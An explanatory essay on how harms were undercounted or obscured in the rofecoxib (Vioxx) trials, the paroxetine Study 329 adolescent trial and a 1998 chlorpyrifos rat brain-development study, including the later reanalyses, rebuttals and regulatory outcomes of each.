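The choice of outcome also helps to explain why Merck's pooled analyses looked so different. Merck counted heart attacks, strokes and vascular deaths as one combined outcome. Jüni's team found an excess of heart attacks but none of strokes (relative risk 1.02) or cardiovascular deaths (0.79). When they used a combined outcome, the relative risk fell from 2.24 for heart attacks alone to 1.55, because including events that a drug does not affect dilutes its measured effect. However, an analyst who fixes a combined outcome in advance cannot later pick whichever event looks worst, and Jüni's team chose heart attacks after VIGOR had drawn attention to them.

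They also suspected that some trials had misclassified heart attacks. In trials where an outside committee reviewed the events, the relative risk was 3.88, compared with 0.79 in the rest. But VIGOR was one of the trials with a committee, so its result may account for most of this difference.

In Ross's analysis, the estimated relative risk fell from 2.18 in December 2000 to 1.35 within six months. The December figure came from 21 mostly small trials with few events, and its confidence interval was wide enough to include all the later estimates. Judging from the intervals, the data added between December 2000 and June 2001 had about six times the statistical weight of all the earlier data, and on their own gave a relative risk of about 1.25. Many of the added events probably came from the Alzheimer's trials, whose elderly participants would have had more deaths and clots than arthritis patients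 even without the drug. This tends to lower a relative risk. An early estimate high enough to attract attention is also likely to be too high, because chance errors that raise an estimate make it more likely to be noticed.

The case against rofecoxib did not weaken as the estimate fell. The estimate settled at around 1.4 while its interval narrowed, and by September 2004 the interval excluded any relative risk below 1.16. A 40% increase in a common cause of death matters more to the public than a doubling of something rare.

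Merck rejected the study. A spokesman told MDedge that it "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx Could Have Been Identified Sooner* discloses that all six authors had worked as paid consultants for people suing the company. This is a reason to check their choices, especially the decision to count deaths from any cause together with clots. But Merck also had a financial interest in its own analyses. It had funded APPROVe, employed five of the 2005 article's authors and held the same participant-level data, so it was well placed to identify any errors Ross's team had made.

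### Events left out of the count

A pooled analysis can only include events that someone has counted. The VIGOR article reported four times as many heart attacks on rofecoxib as on naproxen, while the FDA's files showed five times as many. That corresponds to about 17 heart attacks on rofecoxib in the article and 20 in the files, against 4 on naproxen. The trial's investigators later explained that the heart attacks missing from the article happened after their cutoff date for cardiovascular events, which was about a month before the cutoff for stomach events. Setting a cutoff in advance is normal practice, but using an earlier one for the harm than for the benefit is much harder to justify in a trial that a company runs to change a drug's label.

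Karha and Topol blame the gaps on poor planning and say the trial had no prespecified process for reviewing cardiovascular events. Li says an outside review process did exist, under Merck's standard procedures. Whichever account is right, even the article's lower count showed a large excess.

The Alzheimer's trials, which Merck had cited as evidence that rofecoxib was safe for the heart, show how much the rule for counting deaths can matter. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) reanalysed the raw data, which Kronmal had received while working for a plaintiff's attorney. In April 2001 Merck had analysed the deaths by intention to treat, which counts all participants in the group they were assigned to, even if they stop taking the tablets. Merck's analysis found 34 deaths among 1,069 people assigned to rofecoxib and 12 among 1,078 assigned to placebo, a relative risk of about 3 (1.55 to 5.77).

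Three months later Merck sent the FDA an on-treatment analysis, which leaves out deaths that occur well after a person stops the drug. It showed 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo. That gives a relative risk of about 1.7, with a confidence interval from 0.95 to 3.1, so the difference is no longer statistically significant. The two counts cannot cover exactly the same period, because the on-treatment count should be narrower but includes more placebo deaths. Even so, Merck had seen the larger difference and did not promptly report it to the FDA. Berman also argues from internal emails that company scientists knew of the heart risk while Merck was promoting the drug, which would mean that part of the delay was concealment.

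In APPROVe, investigators counted only events that occurred during treatment or within 14 days of the last dose. Rofecoxib leaves the body quickly, so a heart attack six months after the last tablet may have nothing to do with the drug. But more people stopped taking rofecoxib than placebo, 32% against 25%. High blood pressure was among the most common reasons, and it made 25 people stop rofecoxib but only 7 stop placebo. If the people who stopped were also more likely to have a heart attack later, the rule excluded more future heart attacks from the rofecoxib group than from the placebo group.

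The rule also affected Merck's claim that the risk appeared only after 18 months. Bresalier and colleagues counted 22 confirmed events on rofecoxib and 20 on placebo in the first 18 months, then 24 and 6 in the second 18 months. Merck took this to mean that shorter use was safe. But the rate on rofecoxib rose modestly, from 1.33 to 1.71 events per 100 patients a year, while the rate on placebo fell from 1.13 to 0.38. There is no obvious reason for the placebo rate to fall so much as patients aged, and with only six events, chance could have played a large part. The investigators also chose the 18-month dividing line after seeing the data.

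The researchers later tried to follow everyone for at least a year after treatment. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008) reports 59 heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular or unexplained deaths on rofecoxib and 34 on placebo over this longer period. Under the 14-day rule, the counts for the same combined outcome had been 34 and 18. The relative risk fell slightly, from 2.06 to 1.79 (confidence interval 1.17 to 2.73), but it no longer changed much over time. These results are compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after people stopped taking the drug. They seriously weaken the 18-month claim, although the follow-up reached only 84% of participants.

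### Repeated looks at growing data

Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm, but by less when the tests share data. If a drug is harmless, five tests at the 5% level on entirely separate sets of data have about a 23% chance of giving at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.226). In a cumulative analysis, each test reuses the earlier data, so the results tend to agree and the chance is lower. For five equally spaced tests it is about 14%, nearly three times the intended rate.

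The usual remedy is a stricter threshold at each look. An analyst planning five equally spaced looks can keep the overall false-positive rate at 5% by requiring a p-value below about 0.016 each time. Merck's statisticians similarly planned two analyses of the stomach results in VIGOR, an early look with a threshold of 0.0059 and a final analysis with a threshold of 0.0475. APPROVe had no formal stopping rule, although its safety board looked at the data periodically.

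Jüni's result survives the correction if we assume one look at the end of each year from 1997 to 2001, because the p-value at the end of 2000 was 0.010 and the threshold for five looks is 0.016. But his team recalculated the figure after each of 16 comparisons, which lowers the threshold to roughly 0.008. The 2000 result then narrowly fails, while the 2001 result, at 0.007, narrowly passes. These thresholds are approximate because the trials differed so much in size. They also account only for chance, so they don't address the naproxen problem, which is one of bias.

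Ross's analysis does less well. The threshold for the four dates in the table is about 0.018. The results for December 2000 and June 2001 do not meet it, and the April 2002 result, at 0.02, narrowly misses it. Only the September 2004 result meets it, and by then the data included APPROVe, the trial that led Merck to withdraw the drug. By this standard, comparisons with placebo alone did not establish the harm until that trial.

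Merck and the FDA did not have to wait until 2004 to act. The correction protects against declaring a harmless drug dangerous, and that error would have done patients little harm, since other painkillers were available. By the end of 2000, VIGOR had shown a fivefold difference in heart attacks that chance could not easily explain, and the placebo data showed a difference in the same direction. This evidence was enough to justify a prominent warning and a trial in people at high risk, even if it was too little to justify withdrawal.

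The delay was most dangerous for patients the trials had largely excluded. By Jüni's figures, a year of rofecoxib caused one extra heart attack for every 556 people like those in the trials, but one for every 70 people like the Medicaid patients in Tennessee. An early version of Graham's study, which the FDA posted online in November 2004, estimated that Americans would have had over 27,000 fewer heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths between 1999 and 2003 if those on rofecoxib had taken celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug, instead.

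## Paroxetine: suicidal events recorded under other names

The company that ran Study 329, a trial of the antidepressant paroxetine in adolescents, recorded most suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". The phrase ordinarily means rapid changes in mood, so a reader of the results could not tell that it covered suicidal behaviour. In the rofecoxib trials, by contrast, heart attacks were generally recorded as heart attacks, although analysts disagreed about which ones to count.

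The FDA identified the risk in 2004, after specialists reread the descriptions of individual events in two dozen trials of antidepressants in young people. Outside researchers reanalysed Study 329 in 2015, but the trial's original authors rejected the researchers' conclusions. The journal that had published the trial did not attach a warning to the article until 2025.

### The trial and the 2001 article

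Paroxetine, sold as Paxil in North America and Seroxat in Britain, is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), like fluoxetine (Prozac). SmithKline Beecham, which later became GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), funded Study 329. Between April 1994 and March 1997, psychiatrists at 12 academic centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 people aged 12 to 18 who had been depressed for at least eight weeks. They randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to imipramine (an older antidepressant) and 87 to placebo. The double-blind treatment lasted eight weeks, and patients who improved could continue for another six months.

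The investigators excluded anyone who had a definite plan for suicide or had attempted it during the current episode of depression. This protected the patients, but the trial therefore provided little evidence about those at highest risk. The planners wanted an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point benefit on the Hamilton scale, a 52-point measure of depression.

*Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reports that scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo. The 1.6-point gap between paroxetine and placebo was less than half the difference the planners had considered meaningful, and chance could easily explain it.

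The *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published the trial in July 2001, with Martin Keller of Brown University as first author. The article concluded: "Paroxetine is generally well tolerated and effective for major depression in adolescents." The authors based the claim of effectiveness on four measures that were not in the trial's protocol. In a defence of the article, Keller, Birmaher and colleagues (2016) wrote that the academic authors had added the measures before anyone knew which patients were taking which drug, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young patients. Le Noury's team repeatedly asked GSK for a document from the time that would confirm this but did not receive one.

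The claim that paroxetine was well tolerated was hard to reconcile with the article's own figures. Serious adverse events affected 11 patients on paroxetine, 5 on imipramine and 2 on placebo. The relative risk for paroxetine compared with placebo is 5.1, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 23. The article played down this difference by reporting that the treating doctors had attributed only one of the 11 cases to paroxetine.

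A doctor's opinion about a single patient is much weaker evidence than the comparison with placebo, because depression can make a teenager suicidal without any drug. Le Noury and colleagues found one doctor who knew that a suicidal patient was taking placebo and still rated the event "definitely related to treatment" because the placebo had not helped.

According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an employee of a medical communications company wrote all the drafts of the article, with limited input from the named authors. SmithKline Beecham then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use that regulators had not approved. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) notes that the named authors deny the article was ghostwritten.

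### From a clinician's note to a table

An adverse event passes through several people's hands before it appears in a journal. In Study 329 the steps were roughly these:

1. At each visit, the investigator asked a general question, such as whether the patient felt different since the last assessment. Patients who did not mention suicidal thoughts might leave no record of them.
2. The investigator described the event in his or her own words on a case report form, rated its severity and judged whether the drug had caused it.
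3. The company's staff copied the description into a central listing.
4. A coder replaced the description with a standard term from a dictionary.
5. An analyst grouped the standard terms by body system, such as "digestive" or "nervous system".
6. The authors decided which terms to print in the article.

Some adverse events were lost when the patients' forms were copied into the central listing. Le Noury's team checked the forms of 31 patients on paroxetine and found 159 adverse events, but the listing had 136.

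Coding is necessary to add up events that different doctors describe in different words, but the result depends on the dictionary. SmithKline Beecham used its own dictionary, ADECS, adapted from one the FDA had developed. The company's coders entered suicidal events as "emotional lability" and aggression as "hostility". A psychiatrist who saw several cases of "emotional lability" in a table might take them for tearfulness or irritability, which are common in depressed teenagers.

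The grouping then made the psychiatric events harder to see. The 2001 article had no psychiatric category and put these events under "nervous system", together with headache and dizziness. It listed 115 nervous system events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo, a difference of less than twofold. Headache and dizziness accounted for 54 of the events on paroxetine and 50 of those on placebo. Without them, 61 events remain on paroxetine and 15 on placebo, a difference of about fourfold.

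Finally, the authors reported only the adverse events that affected at least 5% of patients. Suppose nine of the 93 patients on paroxetine had become agitated, and the coders had entered three as "agitation", three as "anxiety" and three as "nervousness". Each term would apply to about 3% of the group, so none would appear in the article, even though almost 10% of the patients had become agitated.

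None of these steps requires an intent to deceive, since a coder may simply apply the dictionary the company supplies.

### The FDA's second look

In 2003 and 2004 the FDA re-examined companies' trials in children and adolescents. It could not simply add up the companies' counts of suicidal events, because different companies might have recorded the same kind of event as a "suicide attempt", "emotional lability" or "accidental injury". The agency therefore worked with researchers at Columbia University on a single system for classifying the events from the written case descriptions, according to the Institute of Medicine's *CNS Clinical Trials* (2010).

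*Columbia Classification Algorithm of Suicide Assessment (C-CASA)* (Posner, Oquendo and colleagues, 2007) describes the system. Specialists in suicidal behaviour read accounts of adverse events from 25 trials, without knowing which treatment each patient had received, and decided which events were suicidal. Concealing the treatment matters because many descriptions are ambiguous. A reader who expects the drug to be dangerous might interpret an unclear injury as a suicide attempt if the patient took the drug and as an accident if the patient took placebo.

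FDA reviewers then pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials with 4,582 patients. Sixteen concerned depression, and the rest obsessive-compulsive disorder, anxiety or attention deficit disorder. The reviewers had participant-level data for every trial.

| Trials | Relative risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All drugs, all conditions | 1.95 | 1.28 to 2.98 |
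| SSRIs in depression | 1.66 | 1.02 to 2.68 |
| One fluoxetine trial, the only trial significant by itself | 4.62 | 1.02 to 20.92 |

The absolute difference across all the trials was about 2 percentage points (1 to 3). With a relative risk of 1.95, this implies that roughly 2% of patients on placebo and 4% on a drug became suicidal, or one extra patient for every 50 treated. A trial would need about 1,140 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, but Study 329 had only about 90. Almost any reviewer who read these trials one at a time would therefore have found no significant difference, even if every company had named the events correctly.

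Nobody in the 24 trials died by suicide. Even if all 4,582 patients had taken a drug, the rule of three means the suicide rate could have been as high as about 1 in 1,500 over the length of a trial. Many patients took placebo, so the upper limit for those on a drug is higher. The analysis shows an increase in suicidal thoughts and behaviour but cannot show whether the drugs cause deaths. Dawson and Pies (2026) argue in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the evidence points to no increase in completed suicide among younger patients and to a protective effect in adults.

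The specialists also had to rely on what the original investigators had written. If an antidepressant makes some withdrawn patients more talkative, they may report suicidal thoughts that patients on placebo keep to themselves. Reclassifying the notes cannot correct for this reporting bias, which would explain a difference in reported thoughts more easily than a difference in suicidal acts.

In 2004 the FDA required a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American drug label, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents taking antidepressants. The warning came about seven years after the last patient in Study 329 finished the eight-week treatment, and three years after the article called paroxetine well tolerated.

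### The 2015 reanalysis

The 2001 article remained uncorrected after the boxed warning, and doctors and researchers continued to cite it. In 2013 Peter Doshi and other researchers started the Restoring Invisible and Abandoned Trials (RIAT) initiative. They asked companies and investigators to publish their unpublished trials and correct their misreported ones. If the owners of a trial declined, RIAT encouraged independent researchers to publish an accurate account. The group wrote to GSK that June, and GSK did not indicate that it would correct any of its trials.

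Le Noury and six colleagues reanalysed Study 329 using GSK's final clinical report, which the company had put on its website, along with the report's appendices and the electronic participant-level data. After long negotiations, GSK also gave them access to the case report forms, about 77,000 pages. The researchers could view these only through a remote connection, one page at a time, and could not print them. They spent about a thousand hours examining the forms of 85 patients who had withdrawn from the trial and eight others who had become suicidal according to GSK's report. At least 1,000 pages were missing.

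To recode the events, a research assistant copied the investigators' original words into spreadsheets without the drug names. Joanna Le Noury or David Healy then assigned each description a term from MedDRA, the dictionary that regulators and companies now use, and the other checked the choice. MedDRA's terms are closer to the doctor's words than those in ADECS were, and they include separate terms for suicidal thoughts and for self-harm. According to the paper, the team added the drug names only after the coding was finished.

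The table compares the number of patients with suicidal or self-injurious behaviour in each account. Le Noury's team did not test the harms for statistical significance, so the last two columns show the results of applying the standard formula to the counts.

| Account | Paroxetine (93 patients) | Imipramine (95) | Placebo (87) | Relative risk, paroxetine against placebo | 95% confidence interval |
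|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4.7 | 0.6 to 39 |
| Company's clinical report | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6.5 | 0.8 to 52 |
| Le Noury and colleagues, 2015 | 11 | 4 | 2 | 5.1 | 1.2 to 23 |

The relative risk is high in all three rows. The reanalysis changed the result mainly by finding more events, which narrowed the interval enough to exclude 1. Even the five cases in the 2001 article should have prompted further investigation, since the best estimate was a nearly fivefold increase in a potentially fatal harm.

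However, the result depends on how a few patients are classified. Le Noury and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could reasonably classify some patients differently, and they single out three cases. If just two of the 11 paroxetine patients were removed from the count, the relative risk would be 4.2, with a confidence interval of about 0.9 to 19.

The evidence of wider psychiatric harm rests on more patients. The team counted 103 psychiatric adverse events on paroxetine and 24 on placebo. The original investigators had rated 32 psychiatric events on paroxetine as severe, against 6 on placebo. One patient can have several events, so these totals are higher than the number of people affected, but reclassifying two or three patients would probably not remove the difference.

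### The original authors' reply

Keller and nine of his co-authors replied in January 2016. They accused the reanalysts of bias, pointing out that Jon Jureidini, the paper's corresponding author, had worked for lawyers suing GSK over Study 329. They also quoted him as telling a newspaper that "we can't protect ourselves completely from our own biases". Jureidini did not code the adverse events, but Healy did, and Le Noury and colleagues disclose that Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in other paroxetine cases.

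Keller and colleagues wrote in their reply that the coders knew which treatment each patient had received, but they gave no evidence for this, and the 2015 paper describes all the coding as blind. Still, Healy could have recognised some cases from his earlier work, so removing the drug names may not have been enough to blind him. The team posted its coding online, so others can check the disputed cases.

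Keller's group also objected that the reanalysis team had examined a non-random third of the case report forms. This could have biased the total number of adverse events, because the team checked forms for 33% of the patients on paroxetine but only 25% of those on placebo. It matters much less for the suicidal events, since the team took those counts from the company's own clinical report. The team was also accused of arbitrarily relabelling "emotional lability" as suicidality, but it coded the investigators' original words from that report, not the company's term.

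A stronger objection is that the two analyses covered different periods. The 2001 article counted events during the eight weeks of treatment, whereas the reanalysis also counted those that occurred while patients were reducing their dose and, for some patients, up to 30 days after they stopped. If suddenly stopping paroxetine causes psychiatric symptoms, as Le Noury's team suspected, patients and their doctors need to know. But some of the 11 events may then reflect withdrawal from the drug, and the three rows of the table do not measure exactly the same thing.

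The original authors also pointed out that MedDRA did not exist in its present form when they ran the trial, and they considered it unfair to judge their work by later methods. But the reanalysis did not need MedDRA to find the events, because the case descriptions already contained them. The Columbia specialists found suicidal events by reading such descriptions, and a psychiatrist could have done the same in 1997.

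Finally, Keller and colleagues cited the FDA's result for Study 329 alone, which was not statistically significant, with an interval from 0.42 to 33.21. The geometric midpoint is about 3.7, which would fit four suicidal patients on paroxetine and one on placebo. If so, the FDA accepted fewer cases than the company had, perhaps because it used a stricter definition or a shorter period. The FDA's result is a good reason not to treat the count of 11 as settled, but it does not support calling the drug well tolerated, because an interval that reaches 33 is compatible with a very large increase in risk.

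The reply quotes Daniel Pine, a psychiatrist outside the dispute, who said the reanalysis added nothing to what doctors had known for years about the benefits and risks of antidepressants in young people. He was largely right about the drugs as a class, since the boxed warning was 11 years old by then. But the reanalysis did add information about how one influential article had come to present the harm as a minor side effect.

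In 2013, before the reanalysis, GSK wrote to Jureidini that the 2001 article "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors" and denied that the article was false, fraudulent or misleading.

### Lawsuits and the journal's review

In 2004 the attorney general of New York sued GSK for consumer fraud, alleging that it had suppressed and misreported data on paroxetine in depressed children, according to *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle the US government's civil and criminal charges. The charges included unlawfully promoting paroxetine for adolescents, and the government alleged that GSK had helped prepare and distribute the misleading article. If the allegation is correct, part of the delay was due to concealment rather than a failure to notice the harm.

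Throughout this time, the journal attached no notice to the article. On 8 September 2025, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families of children who died by suicide after taking paroxetine, sued the journal's owner and its publisher, Elsevier, to force a retraction. On 30 September, the journal issued an expression of concern, a notice that warns readers about an article while it is under review. The journal did not say what the concerns were, and Doshi called the notice "devoid of detail".

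A judge dismissed the lawsuit on 24 March 2026 because Murgatroyd lacked standing. According to Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil 'Study 329'* (2026), the judge ruled that Murgatroyd had not shown the article to be a consumer product under the law he relied on, so the court did not decide whether the article was misleading. Murgatroyd was then still waiting for the results of the journal's review. He has since filed another suit, asking the court to make Elsevier attach a corrective notice to the article before selling access to it (Demasi, *Elsevier sued over continued sale of discredited Study 329*).

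## Chlorpyrifos: a pesticide study re-examined twenty years later

Chlorpyrifos is an insecticide that American regulators first registered in 1965. Like other organophosphates, it blocks acetylcholinesterase, an enzyme that nerve cells need to end a signal. Regulators have mostly set its limits low enough to protect this enzyme. Chlorpyrifos may also damage the developing brain at doses that don't affect the enzyme.

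In 1998 a laboratory working for Dow AgroSciences, the maker of chlorpyrifos, completed a rat study of brain development and reported no effects at the low and middle doses. Twenty years later three academics reanalysed its measurements and reported that pups in both groups had a smaller cerebellum. The laboratory had recorded the relevant numbers but did not make the comparison that would have drawn attention to them, whereas in Study 329 coders had replaced the doctors' descriptions with vaguer terms. European experts accepted the reanalysis, while the makers attributed the finding to the way the laboratory had preserved the brains.

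### How regulators assess a pesticide

A company that wants to sell a pesticide pays for the safety tests. It usually hires a commercial laboratory to run the animal studies under official guidelines and write the reports. In the United States, the company submits the reports to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In the European Union, one member state drafts an assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) organises a review of the draft. Outsiders have usually been unable to read the reports.

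For the latest European review of chlorpyrifos, the maker submitted 100 unpublished studies, probably tens of thousands of pages. Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2018), in *Safety of Safety Evaluation of Pesticides*, argue that authorities may lack the resources to check so much material and therefore depend on companies to report their results completely and correctly. A reviewer short of time can easily accept the laboratory's summary without recalculating anything. Dow repeated the laboratory's conclusion about the rat study in later applications, most recently in 2015.

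### The 1998 rat study

The laboratory gave pregnant rats 0, 0.3, 1 or 5 mg of chlorpyrifos per kilogram of body weight each day, from the sixth day of pregnancy until the pups were about 11 days old. Each group had 20 litters, according to Mie (2019). The staff tested the offspring's movement, startle response, learning and memory. They also measured nine brain dimensions at 11 days and again at about 65 days, when the rats were adults. The measurements at 11 days came from six males and six females per group.

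Maurissen, Hoberman and colleagues published the results in *Lack of selective developmental neurotoxicity in rat pups* (2000). "Selective" refers to damage to the nervous system beyond what general ill health would cause. The researchers reported toxicity only at 5 mg/kg, where the mothers had muscle twitches and the pups grew slowly and died more often. The laboratory attributed the high-dose pups' smaller brains to undernourishment caused by their mothers' illness.

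In *Chlorpyrifos*, an EPA memorandum, Smegal (2000) rejected Dow's claim that the high-dose mothers had neglected their pups. The records showed no sign of neglect, and the laboratory had noted a lack of milk in the stomach for only 14 of the 48 dead pups it examined. Smegal also reported that part of the cortex was smaller in adult females whose mothers had received 1 or 5 mg/kg. The offspring had shown no loss of enzyme activity at 1 mg/kg, so blocking the enzyme did not readily explain the difference.

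The EPA therefore had evidence in 2000 of a brain effect at a dose the laboratory considered harmless, but it still based its limit on the enzyme. From five animal studies, it took 0.03 mg/kg a day as a dose without harmful effect, then divided by 10 because people may be more sensitive than animals and by another 10 because people differ from one another. The resulting limit for long-term intake, 0.0003 mg/kg a day, was one-thousandth of the smallest dose in the rat study. With a margin that large, reviewers may have seen little practical reason to pursue the brain measurements.

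### Cerebellum height and brain weight

Mie, Rudén and Grandjean began with the summary figures published in 2000, which suggested that the cerebellum was smaller in young females at every dose. The cerebellum coordinates movement and contributes to some kinds of thinking. Mie and his colleagues used freedom of information law to get the full study report from the Swedish Chemicals Agency, then divided each pup's cerebellum height by its brain weight. The laboratory had calculated such ratios for some measurements, but not systematically.

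Mie and colleagues found that at 11 days the ratio of cerebellum height to brain weight was 8% to 11% lower in the low- and middle-dose groups than in the controls, in both sexes. At the high dose, cerebellum height was 9% to 14% lower, but brain weight was lower by a similar proportion. The table uses round numbers from these ranges, sets the control group at 100, and treats brain weight at the two lower doses as unchanged.

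| Group | Brain weight | Cerebellum height | Height relative to weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.3 and 1 mg/kg | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 5 mg/kg | 88 | 88 | 100 |

The last column makes the high dose look harmless and the lower doses look harmful, which would be strange for a poison. Much of this pattern comes from dividing a length by a weight. If a brain loses 12% of its weight by shrinking evenly, its height falls by only about 4%, because 0.88 to the power of one third is about 0.96. A 12% fall in height is about three times that. The high-dose result is therefore compatible with an effect on the cerebellum in addition to a general loss of brain weight, which is how Mie and colleagues interpret it.

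The laboratory had instead averaged the changes in all nine brain dimensions. In the high-dose pups, this average was similar to the change in brain weight, which the laboratory took as a sign of general undernourishment. But an average can hide damage to one region. If cerebellum height falls by 10% and the other eight dimensions do not change, the average falls by only 1.1%. The EPA made the same objection in 2000, calling the averaging an "inappropriate and inconclusive manipulation of the data", but Mie and colleagues found no sign that the agency had asked for a correction.

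The reanalysis used only division and Dunnett's test, a standard method from the 1950s for comparing several dose groups with one control group. If the finding is real, it went undetected for about 20 years. Mie and colleagues believe that regulators would probably have asked for further investigation in 1999 if the report had included the comparison.

### The makers' explanation

Juberg, Hoberman and colleagues (2019), in *Letter to the editor regarding "safety of safety evaluation of pesticides"*, replied for the makers and the testing laboratories. Juberg worked for Corteva, which had taken over Dow's pesticide business, and Hoberman had written the original study report. They agreed that some brain regions were significantly smaller in the lower-dose pups at 11 days, but attributed this to how the tissue was preserved. They wrote that the laboratory had followed the usual practice of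 preparing the control and high-dose brains first, so the low- and middle-dose brains had spent an extra 39 days in fixative, which shrinks tissue.

If so, the comparison has a serious flaw, because the low- and middle-dose brains all differed from the control brains in preparation as well as in exposure to chlorpyrifos. This would also explain why the cerebellum was reduced by about the same amount at 0.3 and 1 mg/kg, although the second dose was more than three times the first.

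Mie, Rudén and Grandjean (2019), in *Response to Juberg et al*, gave three reasons for rejecting this explanation. First, the study's description of its methods contradicted the claim of a delay for the 11-day brains. Second, fixative was not known to shrink the cerebellum selectively, yet no other brain measurement was lower at these doses. Third, the laboratory's records showed that some adult brains from the middle-dose group had spent longer in fixative than the controls, but their cerebellum height was not reduced.

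The adult brains are the most direct check on the makers' explanation and count against it, although the softer brain of an 11-day-old pup might shrink more. The reanalysis is more persuasive than the reply, but its finding is based on six animals of each sex per group, so the experiment needs to be repeated with all the brains processed together.

It is also unclear how much the difference affected the rats. Mie reported that cerebellum height was normal by day 65. Juberg and colleagues stressed this recovery and wrote that behaviour was normal even at the highest dose. But Smegal had listed changes in movement and the startle response among the high-dose offspring. Neither side has pointed to a change in behaviour at the two lower doses.

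### Whether the study could detect a known neurotoxin

Normal behaviour in the lower-dose pups is less reassuring because the laboratory had not shown that its tests worked. The guidelines require a laboratory to show that it can detect the damage caused by a substance known to harm the developing nervous system. This laboratory used lead nitrate and found no effect on behaviour, although lead harms developing brains at very low doses.

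Juberg and colleagues suggested that lead nitrate might have been the wrong compound, that the pups might not have absorbed enough, or that the affected pups might have died before birth. They added that the laboratory had detected the effects of three other substances. Mie and colleagues answered that the high dose of lead had been toxic enough to kill, so lack of exposure was implausible. The tests of the other substances covered only movement and used animals of the wrong age. Whatever caused the failure with lead, the behavioural results for chlorpyrifos are weak evidence of safety.

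The pups also received much less chlorpyrifos after birth than their mothers did. The rat brain grows fastest in the weeks after birth, so this is an important period to test. Juberg and colleagues pointed out that chlorpyrifos passes readily into milk. But according to Mie and colleagues, the pups' exposure was about half their mothers' before birth and 50 to 200 times lower than their mothers' at five days old.

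For most of its analyses, the laboratory also counted a result as significant only if the p-value was below 0.02, instead of the usual 0.05. This lowers the chance of detecting a real effect. In a simple comparison of two groups, an 80% chance at 0.05 falls to about two in three at 0.02. The makers attributed the stricter threshold to a 1985 paper by the statistician John Tukey and others, but Mie and colleagues say the paper does not recommend it. The cerebellum result was highly significant in the reanalysis, so the threshold probably did not hide it, but it could have hidden smaller effects.

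### Decisions in Europe and the United States

By the time the reanalysis appeared, American and European regulators already disagreed sharply about chlorpyrifos. The main reason was a study of 254 children in New York, in which Columbia University researchers measured chlorpyrifos in umbilical cord blood. Children with higher levels later did worse on tests of development and working memory. Such a study cannot rule out that other differences between the families explain the results, but it measured exposure in people, at levels probably too low to reach the EPA's enzyme threshold.

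In 2016 the EPA used the Columbia results to propose a limit of 0.0017 micrograms per kilogram a day for children aged one to two. The European limit was 1 microgram. The typical American child of that age took in 0.027 micrograms per kilogram a day through food, about 16 times the proposed American limit but less than 3% of the European one.

EFSA's experts met in April 2019, five months after the reanalysis was published. Spain, which had drafted the assessment, proposed 1 mg/kg as a dose that did not affect the pups' development. EFSA's *Statement on the available outcomes of the human health assessment* (2019) records that the experts gave the reanalysis "particular attention" and that all but one of them set the lowest harmful dose at 0.3 mg/kg. They considered the smaller cerebellum a sign of damage that blocking the enzyme could not explain. EFSA did not address the makers' argument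 about fixative in the statement.

EFSA concluded that chlorpyrifos did not meet the criteria for approval, and the EU ended its approval in 2020. The reanalysis was only part of the reason for this decision. The experts could not set a safe dose because they could not rule out that chlorpyrifos damages DNA. They had not asked for a new brain study, and EFSA wrote that the DNA question would have prevented them from setting a safe dose in any case. The cerebellum finding had more influence on a second conclusion, that chlorpyrifos should be classified as a substance that may damage the unborn child. EFSA based this on the rat study, the research on children and other published work.

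The finding alone would have changed the European limit much less. Dividing 0.3 mg/kg by the usual safety factor of 100, and by another 10 because the study found no harmless dose, gives 0.3 micrograms per kilogram. That is about a third of the existing limit and still far above the American proposal.

The American position changed several times, mostly for other reasons. In 1997 and 2000, the EPA and the manufacturers agreed to end most household uses. In October 2015 the agency announced a plan to revoke all permitted residues on food, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Scientific and medical studies*, but in 2017 a new administrator rejected a petition for a ban. In December 2020 the EPA proposed to go back to limits based on the enzyme, partly because it could not examine the Columbia team's raw data. In *Comments on Proposed Interim Registration Review Decision for Chlorpyrifos* (2021),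 the Emmett Environmental Law & Policy Clinic, on behalf of 23 scientists including the three reanalysts, urged the agency to base a limit on the cerebellum finding instead.

The EPA revoked the food residue limits in August 2021, but a federal appeals court overturned that decision in November 2023. In 2025 governments agreed to add chlorpyrifos to the Stockholm Convention, a treaty on pollutants that persist in the environment, with exemptions for some uses. Listing also depends on a substance's persistence, build-up in living things and spread over long distances, so the decision was not a judgment on the rat study.

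### Studies missing from European files

Mie and Rudén later looked for studies that European authorities had never received. One, which a company sponsored in 2001, tested the effects of a salt of the weedkiller glyphosate on developing rats and found a change in the offspring's movement. Mie and Rudén (2022) report in *What you don't know can still hurt you* that the companies seeking renewed approval of glyphosate included no guideline-compliant study of this kind in their application. The application did not cover that salt, so the companies might argue that the study was irrelevant, but a reviewer could not judge that without seeing it.

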